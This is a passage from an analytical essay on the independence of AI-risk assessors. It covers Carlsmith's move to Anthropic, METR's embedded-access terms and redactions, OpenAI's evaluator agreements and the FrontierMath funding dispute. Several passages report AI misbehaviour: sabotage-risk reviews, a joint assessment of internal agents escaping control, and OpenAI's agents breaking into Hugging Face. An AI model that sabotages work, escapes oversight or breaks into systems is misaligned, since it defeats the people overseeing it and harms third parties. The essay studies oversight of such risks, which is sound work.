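He must also protect confidential information, which he didn't expect to affect his writing on AI risk much.

These are generous terms for a corporate employee. As Carlsmith states them, he could attack Anthropic's lobbying or its safety policy without asking anyone. But the exception covers the subject on which he will have the most inside knowledge. If he came to believe that Claude's constitution was dangerous, he would need the company's permission to explain why from his experience of writing it. The informal updates give nobody a veto, but through them the communications staff may hear of a criticism while he can still soften it. He acknowledges that social pressure, like rules, can restrict a writer, that the public may treat an employee's opinions differently, and that he may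 be too busy to write.

The terms protect his ability to state criticisms, but bias could still stop him from forming them. He takes some comfort from having worked out and published his main views on AI before he joined, and he plans to stay in touch with people who see things differently. He also plans to arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave, although his readers disputed whether he should hold any Anthropic equity. He refuses to promise that his views will never move towards his colleagues', because he may learn from them. That is reasonable, but if he comes to think better of Anthropic, his readers will find it hard to tell whether he learned something or simply adopted his colleagues' views.

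His move endorses Anthropic to a degree, since he feels better about its attitude to safety than about some of its competitors'. But he is substantially more worried about misaligned AI than he thinks is typical there, and he suspects he would push harder for regulation. He thinks it was bad that the company once used secret non-disparagement agreements. He won't feel obliged to defend Anthropic, or to speak out whenever he disagrees with it. Readers who know this won't mistake his silence for approval, but they also can't learn anything about his views from it.

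### His case against his employer, and his grounds for leaving

Carlsmith criticises the industry more harshly than many of its opponents. He puts the chance of catastrophe in double digits, and writes that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing or playing an important part in human extinction or disempowerment, and that everyone who works there should face this. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk. The best plan he can describe for superintelligence is either to get lucky or to have weaker AI systems solve the problem in a hurry, and he thinks every developer is on course for that gamble or a worse one. In his view, the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify the danger, and the only viable justification is that someone else will build it anyway.

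He concludes that nobody in a wiser world would allow Anthropic to do what it is doing. He doesn't think this means the company should shut down on its own, because some competitors would carry on. But he thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

One reader commented that the essay fully justified not working at Anthropic and then reached the opposite conclusion. Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the objections and the answers differently. The first reader's better point was that Carlsmith had overlooked the obvious alternative of working against the companies. The reader suggested that, with his ability, he might have made an effective lobbyist or diplomat for an international treaty. Carlsmith does discuss working for restraint from outside, but only in general terms, and he does not discuss his own options.

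If he can't do roughly the amount and kind of public writing he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave the company. If he decides that joining was a mistake, he hopes to say so and resign. But if he does leave, he thinks the most likely reason is that he could do better work elsewhere, rather than the ethics of working for an AI company.

### Karnofsky's argument about competitive companies

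Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board for four years before he joined Anthropic in early 2025 to advise it on risks from advanced AI. That July he recorded the interview in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, in which he argued that there are ways to reduce risk that only a competitive frontier company can use. He was most excited about three:

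1. A company can develop a safety measure until it is cheap and practical, so that rivals come under pressure to adopt it. His example was Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which make it much harder to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Getting them to work at all took a good deal of effort, and making them cheap took more.
2. A company that gains recruits by being responsible pushes its rivals to compete on responsibility.
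3. A company can observe how powerful models behave in tests and in use, and tell the world, whatever its rivals do.

All three depend on the company keeping up in the race, and that might leave it little to spend on safety. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that within a couple of years Anthropic might have to devote nearly all its resources to competing, and Karnofsky called this "a very strong possibility". He hoped that talented people would keep joining because of the company's concern for safety, which would give it some slack, and that well-chosen measures would cost little. His argument therefore supports working inside a company to secure cheap safety measures, but it gives little reason to expect that insiders could secure expensive ones.

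Karnofsky also disputes the idea that taking part in the race is wrong in itself. He says the idea makes sense if every company would like to slow down and speeds up only because the others do, but he believes too many of the people involved don't want to slow down at all. He expects that if everyone who shared his fears left the industry, progress would slow slightly but the outcome would be worse overall. In Wiblin's summary of the interview, Karnofsky compares the situation to being surrounded by tigers, where a man who tries to kill them isn't betraying them.

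Some of his colleagues describe the industry differently. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Fortune, 2026). If this is true of several leading companies, some would slow down if the others did, which makes joining the race harder to defend. Both men offered only their impressions of what other people want.

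Karnofsky does not think everyone who cares about safety should join Anthropic. He is married to its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, and told 80,000 Hours that much of a nonprofit's value lies in its neutrality, which he could not offer wherever he worked. He therefore gave up very little independence by taking the job. His reasoning is sound, but it doesn't apply to Carlsmith or to most other assessors, who had more independence to lose.

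Karnofsky also says that people shouldn't trust company employees, including him, but should listen to their arguments and allow for whatever might be distorting them. If everyone followed this advice, nobody would rely on his word, and he would not have the kind of duty that Hardwig's and Baier's work supports. Wiblin objected that outsiders lack the information to judge whether a company's decisions are reasonable, and Karnofsky agreed that it was "just tough out there". His advice may work for another researcher, but a legislator who cannot follow the arguments still has to rely on somebody's word.

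Karnofsky and Elmore also disagree about how much harm an insider's silence does. Elmore thinks the criticism that company jobs suppress could change society's view of AI. Karnofsky says that he constantly tells people how terrifying the situation is, with little apparent effect, and that almost nothing would change if everyone who hides such views said so publicly. He expects political will to come from new evidence, such as a scientific finding about misaligned AI or an incident that people manage to understand. If he is right, an assessor who gives up public criticism to produce that evidence does more good than one who keeps criticising.

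### Why 80,000 Hours recommends some of these jobs

80,000 Hours and Koehler base their defence of jobs at AI companies on what each job does. Safety research, protecting models from theft, and work on a company's safety policies can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it. People who do this work inside a company also have stronger models, more computing power and better access to the staff who must carry out a policy than people outside do. Most other jobs, from sales to making models more capable, mainly help the company go faster, and the article advises readers to avoid them unless they have great confidence in the company's leaders.

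According to the article, an employee may help to build a culture that takes safety seriously, but the hope of changing a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job there. This weakens the case for a famous assessor to join a company if she expects to have influence mainly because people respect her.

It also rejects the common excuse that someone else would do the job anyway. A company that makes a candidate an offer probably expects her to do the work better than the next person on its list. If the company is right and the work is harmful, she will do more harm than her replacement would have. A candidate who claims that her replacement would do just as much harm but less good has to explain why she would differ from that person only in helpful ways. She can do so if she would do the same engineering but be more likely to object to a reckless decision.

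Remmelt Ellen thinks that even safety jobs do harm. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024), he argued that safety techniques make AI products more useful, that managers can order safety staff to do commercial work, and that a visible safety team helps a company recruit idealists and win over politicians. He also complained that many users of 80,000 Hours' job board would click through to an advertisement without seeing the board's warnings. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours replied that company jobs, even some outside safety, can be the best next step for some readers, which is why the board lists them. In its revised article later in 2024, 80,000 Hours was more worried about the companies because of events over the previous year, but still recommended some of the jobs.

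Ellen argued that one researcher who turns down a job makes little difference, but that if the whole safety community refused such jobs, the public would learn that the people who understood the danger best wouldn't take part. A commenter answered that the companies would hire less worried people and go on advertising their concern for safety. Both could be right, because Ellen was predicting the effect of a public boycott, and the commenter the effect of one person quietly declining an offer.

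As a rule of thumb, Karnofsky suggested to 80,000 Hours that out of ten talented candidates focused on safety, eight or nine should go to the most responsible company they can find and one or two to a company that needs them more. He worries that if most of them went to the worst companies, being responsible would no longer help a company recruit. The rule doesn't cover how many people should stay outside companies altogether, which is what matters most for assessors.

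80,000 Hours discloses that its largest donor is the funder that Karnofsky co-founded and used to lead.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it from within, which he called voice. Carlsmith plans to use voice at Anthropic and keep the option of exit. Hirschman thought that the two can support each other, since managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave. But exit can also weaken voice, because the members who care most about quality are often the first to go, and they would have complained most effectively. If the worried staff at a frontier company resigned at every disappointment, soon nobody would be left to object.

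Hirschman also noticed that some organisations produce things that nobody can escape, even by leaving. A researcher who resigns from an AI company still has to live in a world with its models, which gives her a reason to stay and argue, or to leave and keep arguing from outside.

The same reasoning can trap an employee in the company. Hirschman, thinking partly of American officials during the Vietnam War, saw that as an organisation's conduct deteriorates, people may become more convinced that they must stay to prevent the worst. An employee who believes that her company is close to building something catastrophic has a stronger reason to stay every year, so she may never find the right moment to leave.

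Hirschman was writing about people who already belonged to an organisation. Carlsmith was joining one, and he already had a voice, since many people outside Anthropic and some inside it took his essays seriously. Hirschman's account of exit and voice is therefore a better argument for staying at a company than for joining it. Someone who joins has to show that her voice will count for more inside the company than it did outside.

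Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Hubinger, who stayed, publicly supported him, which combined exit with voice. Coxon's warnings reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, Fortune reported. Marks, another current employee, wrote that the more senior the employee, the more worried they were. Sceptics could have dismissed Coxon alone as a disgruntled former employee, but that would have been harder once people who had stayed agreed with him. The size of the audience and the promised bill are some evidence against Karnofsky's belief that speaking out changes almost nothing, though neither is a change in the law or in what the companies do.

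### When preventing harm outweighs the duty

A doctor should break a promise to meet a friend if someone injured in the street needs treatment, though she owes the friend an explanation afterwards. Supporters of joining think an assessor's duty to her readers can be overridden in the same way. If her work inside a company lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it would save, on average, about 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. Disappointing her readers seems unlikely to outweigh that.

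But the same arithmetic applies to what she does outside. If her independent judgement helps legislators to write a better law, and lowers the chance of extinction by two in a million, she should stay where she is. The stakes are enormous on both sides, so they do not favour either. Her choice should depend on the difference between her influence inside and outside, which she has to estimate with very little evidence. Her duty to her readers matters most when the estimates are close, because that duty is definite and the difference in influence is a guess.

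Supporters also say that working inside a company makes an assessor a better witness. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells employees of frontier companies that they have "rare expertise and influence", and two of its three examples from OpenAI are people who left. Jade Leung, who led OpenAI's governance work, became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former policy researcher, founded a forecasting group and co-wrote the influential *AI 2027* report. In the third example, current employees raised concerns about OpenAI's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments from the company.

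80,000 Hours chose these success stories, so they show what is possible, not what usually happens. They also suggest that the public may gain most from an insider's expertise after she leaves. Her employer controls some of what she can say while she works there, and confidentiality may cover the most useful parts even after that. 80,000 Hours and Koehler warn that governments and third-party evaluators may hesitate to hire a former insider, especially if she still has a financial stake in the company, though Leung's career shows that they don't always.

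An insider's warning may also be more convincing because it could cost her money. In the earlier calculation, the assessor with a tie criticised 40 of 100 bad companies and 5 of 100 good ones, so a listener who heard her criticise a company could be 89% confident that it was bad. Suppose that having shares at risk makes her more careful about unfounded criticism, so that she criticises only 2 of the good companies. Then 40 of the 42 companies she criticises are bad, and the listener should be 95% confident. Her extra care doesn't help the listener identify the 60 bad companies that she fails to criticise.

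An insider's warning also loses its extra credibility if listeners think it serves her interests. Anyone who shares David Sacks's suspicion that Anthropic uses fear to win favourable rules will not be impressed when its staff say that AI could kill everyone. If she would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, it should not change the listener's mind at all. The content of the warning matters, though. Saying that the technology is terrifyingly powerful might help to sell it, but Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence is much harder to mistake for advertising.

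The most troubling feature of the case for joining is that the person who joins also judges whether joining was right. Carlsmith will decide whether Anthropic is still good for the world, whether he can write freely enough and whether his opinions have changed for good reasons, all while working in the environment that he fears might distort his views. People who stay independent also judge their own choice, and they may overestimate how much their independence achieves. But someone who joins by mistake may gradually lose the ability to recognise the mistake, which someone who stays outside by mistake usually keeps.

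80,000 Hours and Koehler advise employees to keep friends whose incomes don't depend on the company and to stay financially and psychologically ready to quit. An assessor could go further by announcing, before she starts, which events would make her resign, and choosing events that outsiders could verify. Outsiders can't verify most of Carlsmith's stated grounds for leaving. They can count the essays he publishes, but they can't know which ones he would have written if he hadn't joined.

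## The case for access without employment, and the ties outsiders keep

Carlsmith joined Anthropic partly to find out what he had been missing as an outsider. Six METR researchers now have desks there and can use many of the company's internal systems, but Anthropic doesn't pay them. People who favour this arrangement think an assessor can learn most of what an insider knows without the ties that would make her less credible.

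Advocates of access without employment agree with the defenders of independence that an assessor must refuse pay and shares from the companies she assesses for as long as others rely on her. She may leave the role and take a job at a company. They also agree with Carlsmith and Karnofsky that much of the important evidence is inside the companies. They want companies to admit assessors on terms that the assessors publish. A legislator who cannot check a finding about a dangerous model can still understand that the evaluator spent only two days on the premises, or that the company deleted part of her report. A novice can check terms of access, just as he can check an expert's interests, which are on Goldman's list.

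### What METR refuses and what it accepts

METR is the main test of this position because it has worked with most of the frontier companies and has written at length about the conditions of that work. It relies on donations and a small income from advising the European AI Office, a regulator. It has accepted no funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations that employees of frontier companies make or direct. It was once open to gifts from individual employees, other than senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

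METR's conflict-of-interest policy makes accurate and impartial assessment of companies its highest priority. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the remaining ones in its report on the company concerned.

METR accepts access to models and large numbers of free tokens, the units companies use to measure and charge for model use. It uses the tokens for general research and engineering as well as evaluations, and would otherwise have to buy them. It could probably afford to buy more, since METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in new funding commitments over the six months to August 2026. Access to unreleased models is a harder tie to give up, because METR can't buy it with donations.

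Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a similar standard. Evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that they also need expertise, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. METR meets the financial part of the standard but probably not the operational part, because it could not do this work if companies stopped cooperating. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation, which seems at odds with the financial part, although a firm of Accenture's size may not depend on one client.

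Readers can't see all of METR's dealings with companies. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within the organisation, which METR applies to information about its funding and company relationships as well as to technical secrets. Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, since no company would discuss an unreleased model with an organisation that published their correspondence. But readers deciding whether to trust METR must partly rely on it to disclose the relevant ties.

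### From private pilots to published reports

In early 2023 METR was still a team called ARC Evals, inside the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. It tested GPT-4 and an early version of Claude under non-disclosure agreements. It had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally agreed that those findings would affect whether the models were released. OpenAI gave the team several early versions of GPT-4, but not the version that went on sale, and did not let it fine-tune the model (train it further to see what else it could do).

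METR later insisted that it had not audited either model. Some people had assumed that it officially oversaw the leading companies and would warn the public about anything alarming. Independent testing had given the models a false endorsement, though nobody had acted in bad faith, because the public could easily take it to mean that somebody had approved them.

By October 2025 METR could tell readers much more. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against human wishes. METR read the full report, internal evidence and an internal critique of the report, interviewed important employees, and asked whether anyone at the company had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic then asked METR to comment publicly on the passages Anthropic planned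 to remove, including whether the reasons for removing them were good and whether the missing material mattered to any disagreement between the two organisations.

METR judged the redactions reasonable on balance. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a summary of some of the withheld information about differences between models. But METR's conclusion depended on a checklist of assumptions, and METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to it.

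The review also shows how private discussion changes what the public reads. An earlier draft listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems with Anthropic's report, and the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Some of the difference is because Anthropic corrected several of the faults. A reader who saw only the final version would think better of the company's first attempt than METR did, but METR gave the earlier figures in a footnote, so a careful reader can allow for this.

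METR dealt with the problem better in its next dispute with Anthropic. In May 2026 it published its original review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report, along with an updated review that anticipated the company's corrections, and advised readers to use the original. METR wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research was very low. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because evidence from elsewhere supported it.

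This is good evidence that an assessor can depend on a company's cooperation and still criticise it in public. It is weaker evidence that the assessor would publish a verdict the company feared, because METR disputed Anthropic's reasoning but accepted its conclusion.

### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a joint assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might escape control. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided what non-public information METR could release, it wrote a public report.

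METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the companies had no right to approve the public version. Some earlier agreements required METR to submit its evaluations for review and approval. This time the companies received a courtesy draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes for accuracy or to add information.

The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could leave without explanation at any time before it approved its information for release, so it could withdraw if it disliked METR's private report on it. Four companies finished, and readers cannot tell whether any others started and then withdrew.

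Companies that withdraw silently from an assessment can make its results misleading. Suppose ten companies join, five of them careful and five careless, and three of the careless ones withdraw after reading their private reports. The public report then covers seven companies, of which five (71%) are careful. A reader who didn't know about the withdrawals would conclude that most of the companies that joined were careful, when only half were. Even just disclosing that three companies had withdrawn would prevent the mistake.

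METR acknowledged that its need for cooperation affected the report. It offered the silent exit partly to maintain good relations with companies, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It still stood by its conclusions, and it recommended clearer disclosure rules for future assessments.

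METR deserves credit for these admissions, but they describe the reluctance to criticise that people usually attribute to employees. A donor choosing which company's safety work to praise would have wanted the comparisons. One reader commented under the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

The same imbalance affected METR's next major investigation. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR examined the attack with Redwood Research, as Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* recounts. OpenAI at first planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. The data from that visit had gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice to examine more data and run further experiments. If OpenAI had not invited them back, they would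 have had to publish with the gaps or not publish at all.

### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". According to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

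The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on terms. In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR publicly proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

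Under those terms, the six METR researchers see roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see, apart from customer data, legally privileged material and the models' design. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. The company withholds the models' design because the evaluators may also work with its rivals, though it says it will generally try to share details when the need is great enough.

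Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can insist on redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators in Anthropic's middle tier see less but have similar rights to publish.

The six also work apart from the rest of METR, and their work is hidden even from METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it excludes most of the colleagues best able to spot bias in the six researchers' arguments.

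Redaction can still remove a lot from an outside study. Anthropic cut most of the reasoning for the 80% estimate from METR's 11-week study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It also cut METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, as thezvi points out, which a reader deciding whether progress will soon slow down would want more than almost anything else in the study. Anthropic could therefore keep outsiders from testing METR's conclusion, even though it could not stop METR from publishing an unwelcome one.

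### OpenAI's narrower version

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, OpenAI offers them some of the resources its own researchers use, such as training data, source code and conversations with staff.

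Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive the people who run them, has the most fully described terms of access. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and that Apollo is allowed to explain the limits of their work publicly. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

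Apollo has less freedom to use what employees tell it. Suppose an engineer tells one of the six that the company switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule guards against gossip and honest mistakes, but it also lets the company withhold confirmation of an embarrassing fact. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions, but readers would not know what the missing information was.

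The other three agreements are narrower:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial, error and reward). It can set its own priorities within that run, but the scope is smaller than it had proposed. OpenAI has agreed only provisionally to a second, broader assessment, of its monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the tests that OpenAI uses to check alignment. It cannot tell the public its results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
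- Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers and publish some of what it learns.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but denied that OpenAI had kept Altman's promise. The projects are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may speak to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the first task in Amodei's pledge. All three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed that autumn also thought the company had retreated. In his last week there, Mikita Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" after watching outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access.

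OpenAI calls this a first phase and plans to begin a longer assessment with Transluce in early 2027, with broader access. When the pilots were announced, thezvi hoped they would lead to something closer to the pledge. No law required OpenAI to admit anyone, so even narrow access is better than none. But readers may assume that an assessor who calls herself embedded can see everything, so they need to know how much less she sees at one company than at another.

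The main terms of these arrangements were as follows.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators could see | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilots with GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | Early models, but not the GPT-4 that went on sale | The companies |
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, 2025 | The full report, internal evidence, some staff | Anthropic redacted its report, and METR commented on the redactions |
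| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | METR, but companies could redact or leave silently |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see | METR, subject to narrow redactions it can dispute |
| Apollo inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Apollo, subject to redactions and to limits on using staff statements |

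### Access that a company can withdraw

Gyges thinks METR cannot restrain Anthropic at all. He argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. He thinks the proposal is so inadequate that it looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight.

Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Clubic notes that Anthropic concedes the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and could decline to renew an agreement, whereas a bank cannot remove a supervisor it dislikes, because she is there by law. This matters because an evaluator who expects not to be renewed may soften a report long before anyone threatens her, just as an employee may hold back for fear of dismissal.

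The threat to expel an evaluator is less useful to a company that has made its promises in public. Amodei named METR in his pledge, so if Anthropic expelled it after a critical report, journalists would ask why. A company that has never named its evaluator would not face that question, which is another reason to publish the terms before the work starts. Credible replacements are also scarce. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers.

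Scarcity also limits the work METR can do. Its website lists about 25 technical staff, and six would be a large share to commit to one company. Gyges is right that a team this size cannot supervise Anthropic as a regulator supervises a bank, but it can still investigate particular questions and tell the public what it could not examine.

### Donors with shares and donations from staff

METR refuses company money but still has indirect financial links to the companies. In May 2021 Anthropic announced its first large funding round, of $124 million, led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, also took part. METR's list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that Schmidt founded with his wife. METR also credits recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Tallinn.

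Either man may since have sold or given away his shares, and there is no evidence that either has tried to influence METR's findings. Tallinn also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which shows that a donor's views need not follow his investments. But a donor who owns part of a company can gain or lose from what METR writes about it. The page where METR names its supporters doesn't list how much each gave or what each owns, so readers have to work out the connection themselves.

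David Sacks has attacked METR for its links to people and investors connected with Anthropic, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. The article also mentions funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has long funded AI safety. METR's donors also include Pew and the Packard Foundation, which are not particularly associated with AI safety. A wide range of donors helps because METR could lose one and carry on.

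Donations from company staff may soon become a bigger problem for the field. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged company shares worth billions of dollars. Anthropic's stock-market listing will make it easier to turn such shares into grants. Much of the money for assessing AI companies could then come from people who became rich by working for one.

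METR has already refused that money from current employees, but the sentence on its website does not mention former employees who still own shares, or outside investors. An evaluator could ask donors about large holdings in the companies it assesses, and either refuse the gift or list the holding beside the donor's name. The cost would be considerable, since many of the people who care enough about AI to fund evaluations have invested in it.

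### Friends and future employers

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. Gyges praises METR's candour but compares its ties with the legal standard for accountants, under which an auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the company would usually count as conflicted. By that standard, he argues, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

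The rules for accountants are based on another firm being able to take over, but AI evaluation has no such pool of replacements. If every evaluator with a close friend at Anthropic withdrew, the company might face less scrutiny rather than fairer scrutiny. METR could still favour people with few ties to Anthropic's staff when choosing the six it sends there, and say that it did so. A shared office is a weaker excuse than a scarcity of experts, because METR could rent a different office.

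Elmore listed the hope of a later job among the reasons for silence. It may be the hardest tie for outsiders to see, because it can exist without an application, an offer or even a conversation. Frontier companies recruit the same specialists as METR and can pay them much more, so many evaluators are assessing their most likely next employer. OpenAI's protocols for its four evaluators provide for conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". In auditing, a cooling-off period is a wait before an auditor can take certain jobs with a client. It gives the auditor less reason to please the client now, though an auditor willing to wait may still hope for the job.

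An outside evaluator can also hope to be bought by a company it assesses. Citing a report in The Information, thezvi says that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more useful on its own. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But its investors now know roughly what OpenAI might pay, and thezvi thinks Goodfire's evaluation of OpenAI looks much like contract work.

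### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The clearest case of an undisclosed tie involves FrontierMath, a mathematics test released in November 2024 by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI. Its problems were original, many were hard enough to occupy a specialist for hours or days, and AI systems could solve fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Epoch revised its paper that day to say that OpenAI had supported the work.

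Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known this. After an anonymous critic raised the matter on the forum LessWrong in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around when o3 launched. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to a large part of the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch was holding back. It had promised orally not to train models on them. Besiroglu admitted that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

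Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and published a score of about 10%. OpenAI's higher December score came from a different version with more computing power, so the gap does not prove that the earlier figure was dishonest. By publishing the lower score, Epoch showed that it was still willing to release a result its funder would not have chosen.

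The harm came from the secrecy, because people who read about o3's score in December did not know that the company taking the test had paid for it and held many of the answers. Had they known, they could have wanted stronger proof that the test was fair. They were in the same position as the listener in the earlier calculation who did not know about the assessor's tie. The mathematicians had a separate complaint, because some might have refused to help OpenAI if anyone had asked them.

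FrontierMath also shows that staying outside a company is not enough. Epoch's staff were not OpenAI employees, but its contract prevented it from telling people something they needed to know to judge its work. Carlsmith, who works for a frontier company, published his restrictions before he started, so on this point at least, readers could judge his position better than Epoch's.

### Donors who reward alarm

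METR has an interest in finding that AI is dangerous, which people who criticise it for being too close to the companies sometimes overlook. It studies whether developers are "on track to lose control" of their AI systems, and its president, Chris Painter, has called it "humanity's preparedness team". Donors who fear AI are more likely to fund such a team. The dates of METR's $71 million in commitments do not show that frightening news produced the money, but METR would probably raise less if the danger came to seem small.

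The same is true of campaigners for a pause and of writers whose subscribers expect them to criticise the companies. Few of them publish terms as detailed as METR's.

METR's record is some evidence against this suspicion. In 2025 it agreed with Anthropic that the risk from two models was very low, and in May 2026 it rejected much of the company's evidence but accepted its reassuring conclusion. An organisation that only wanted to frighten its donors would have published the criticism without accepting the conclusion. But readers can't tell from these cases whether METR's judgement is neutral, since its need for access might push it towards reassurance while its donors push it towards alarm.

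Ajeya Cotra (2026), writing for herself and not for METR, warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies was premature. An auditor checks accounts against settled rules, but the science of how humans might lose control of AI is at an early stage. Companies don't make standard safety claims that someone could simply confirm or refute, and nobody has an agreed method for finding out whether a powerful system might try to escape control. Evaluators therefore have to use a lot of judgement, and she did not think the world could develop safety standards this way if outsiders cannot examine that judgement.

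If she is right, published terms solve only part of the problem. Readers can learn from them how much an assessor saw and who could edit the assessor's work, but not whether the assessor weighed the evidence well. If the evidence were public, sceptics of AI risk could check the assessment for exaggeration, and critics of the companies could check it for excessive politeness. Anthropic has legitimate secrets, including some that could help criminals, but each important finding it redacts leaves the public more dependent on the impartiality of six people to whom it gave access.

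## Whether money and colleagues bias sincere experts

Carlsmith means to judge Anthropic fairly, and so, presumably, do the six METR researchers who now have desks there. But good intentions are little protection against bias if a tie to the company can change what a person believes without her noticing. Psychologists and economists have looked for this effect among auditors, litigants, drug researchers and pollution inspectors, who also have ties to interested parties. The main difficulty is telling bias from lying. An auditor who approves doubtful accounts may have persuaded herself that they are sound, or she may know that they are not and want to keep the client.

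### Auditors and imagined clients

Moore and colleagues asked 139 US auditors from the Big Four accounting firms to judge five sets of accounts. Each contained a problem that accounting rules did not clearly settle, such as whether a company could count certain revenue now or had to wait. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them to audit it, and half that they were working for a potential outside investor. The auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%.

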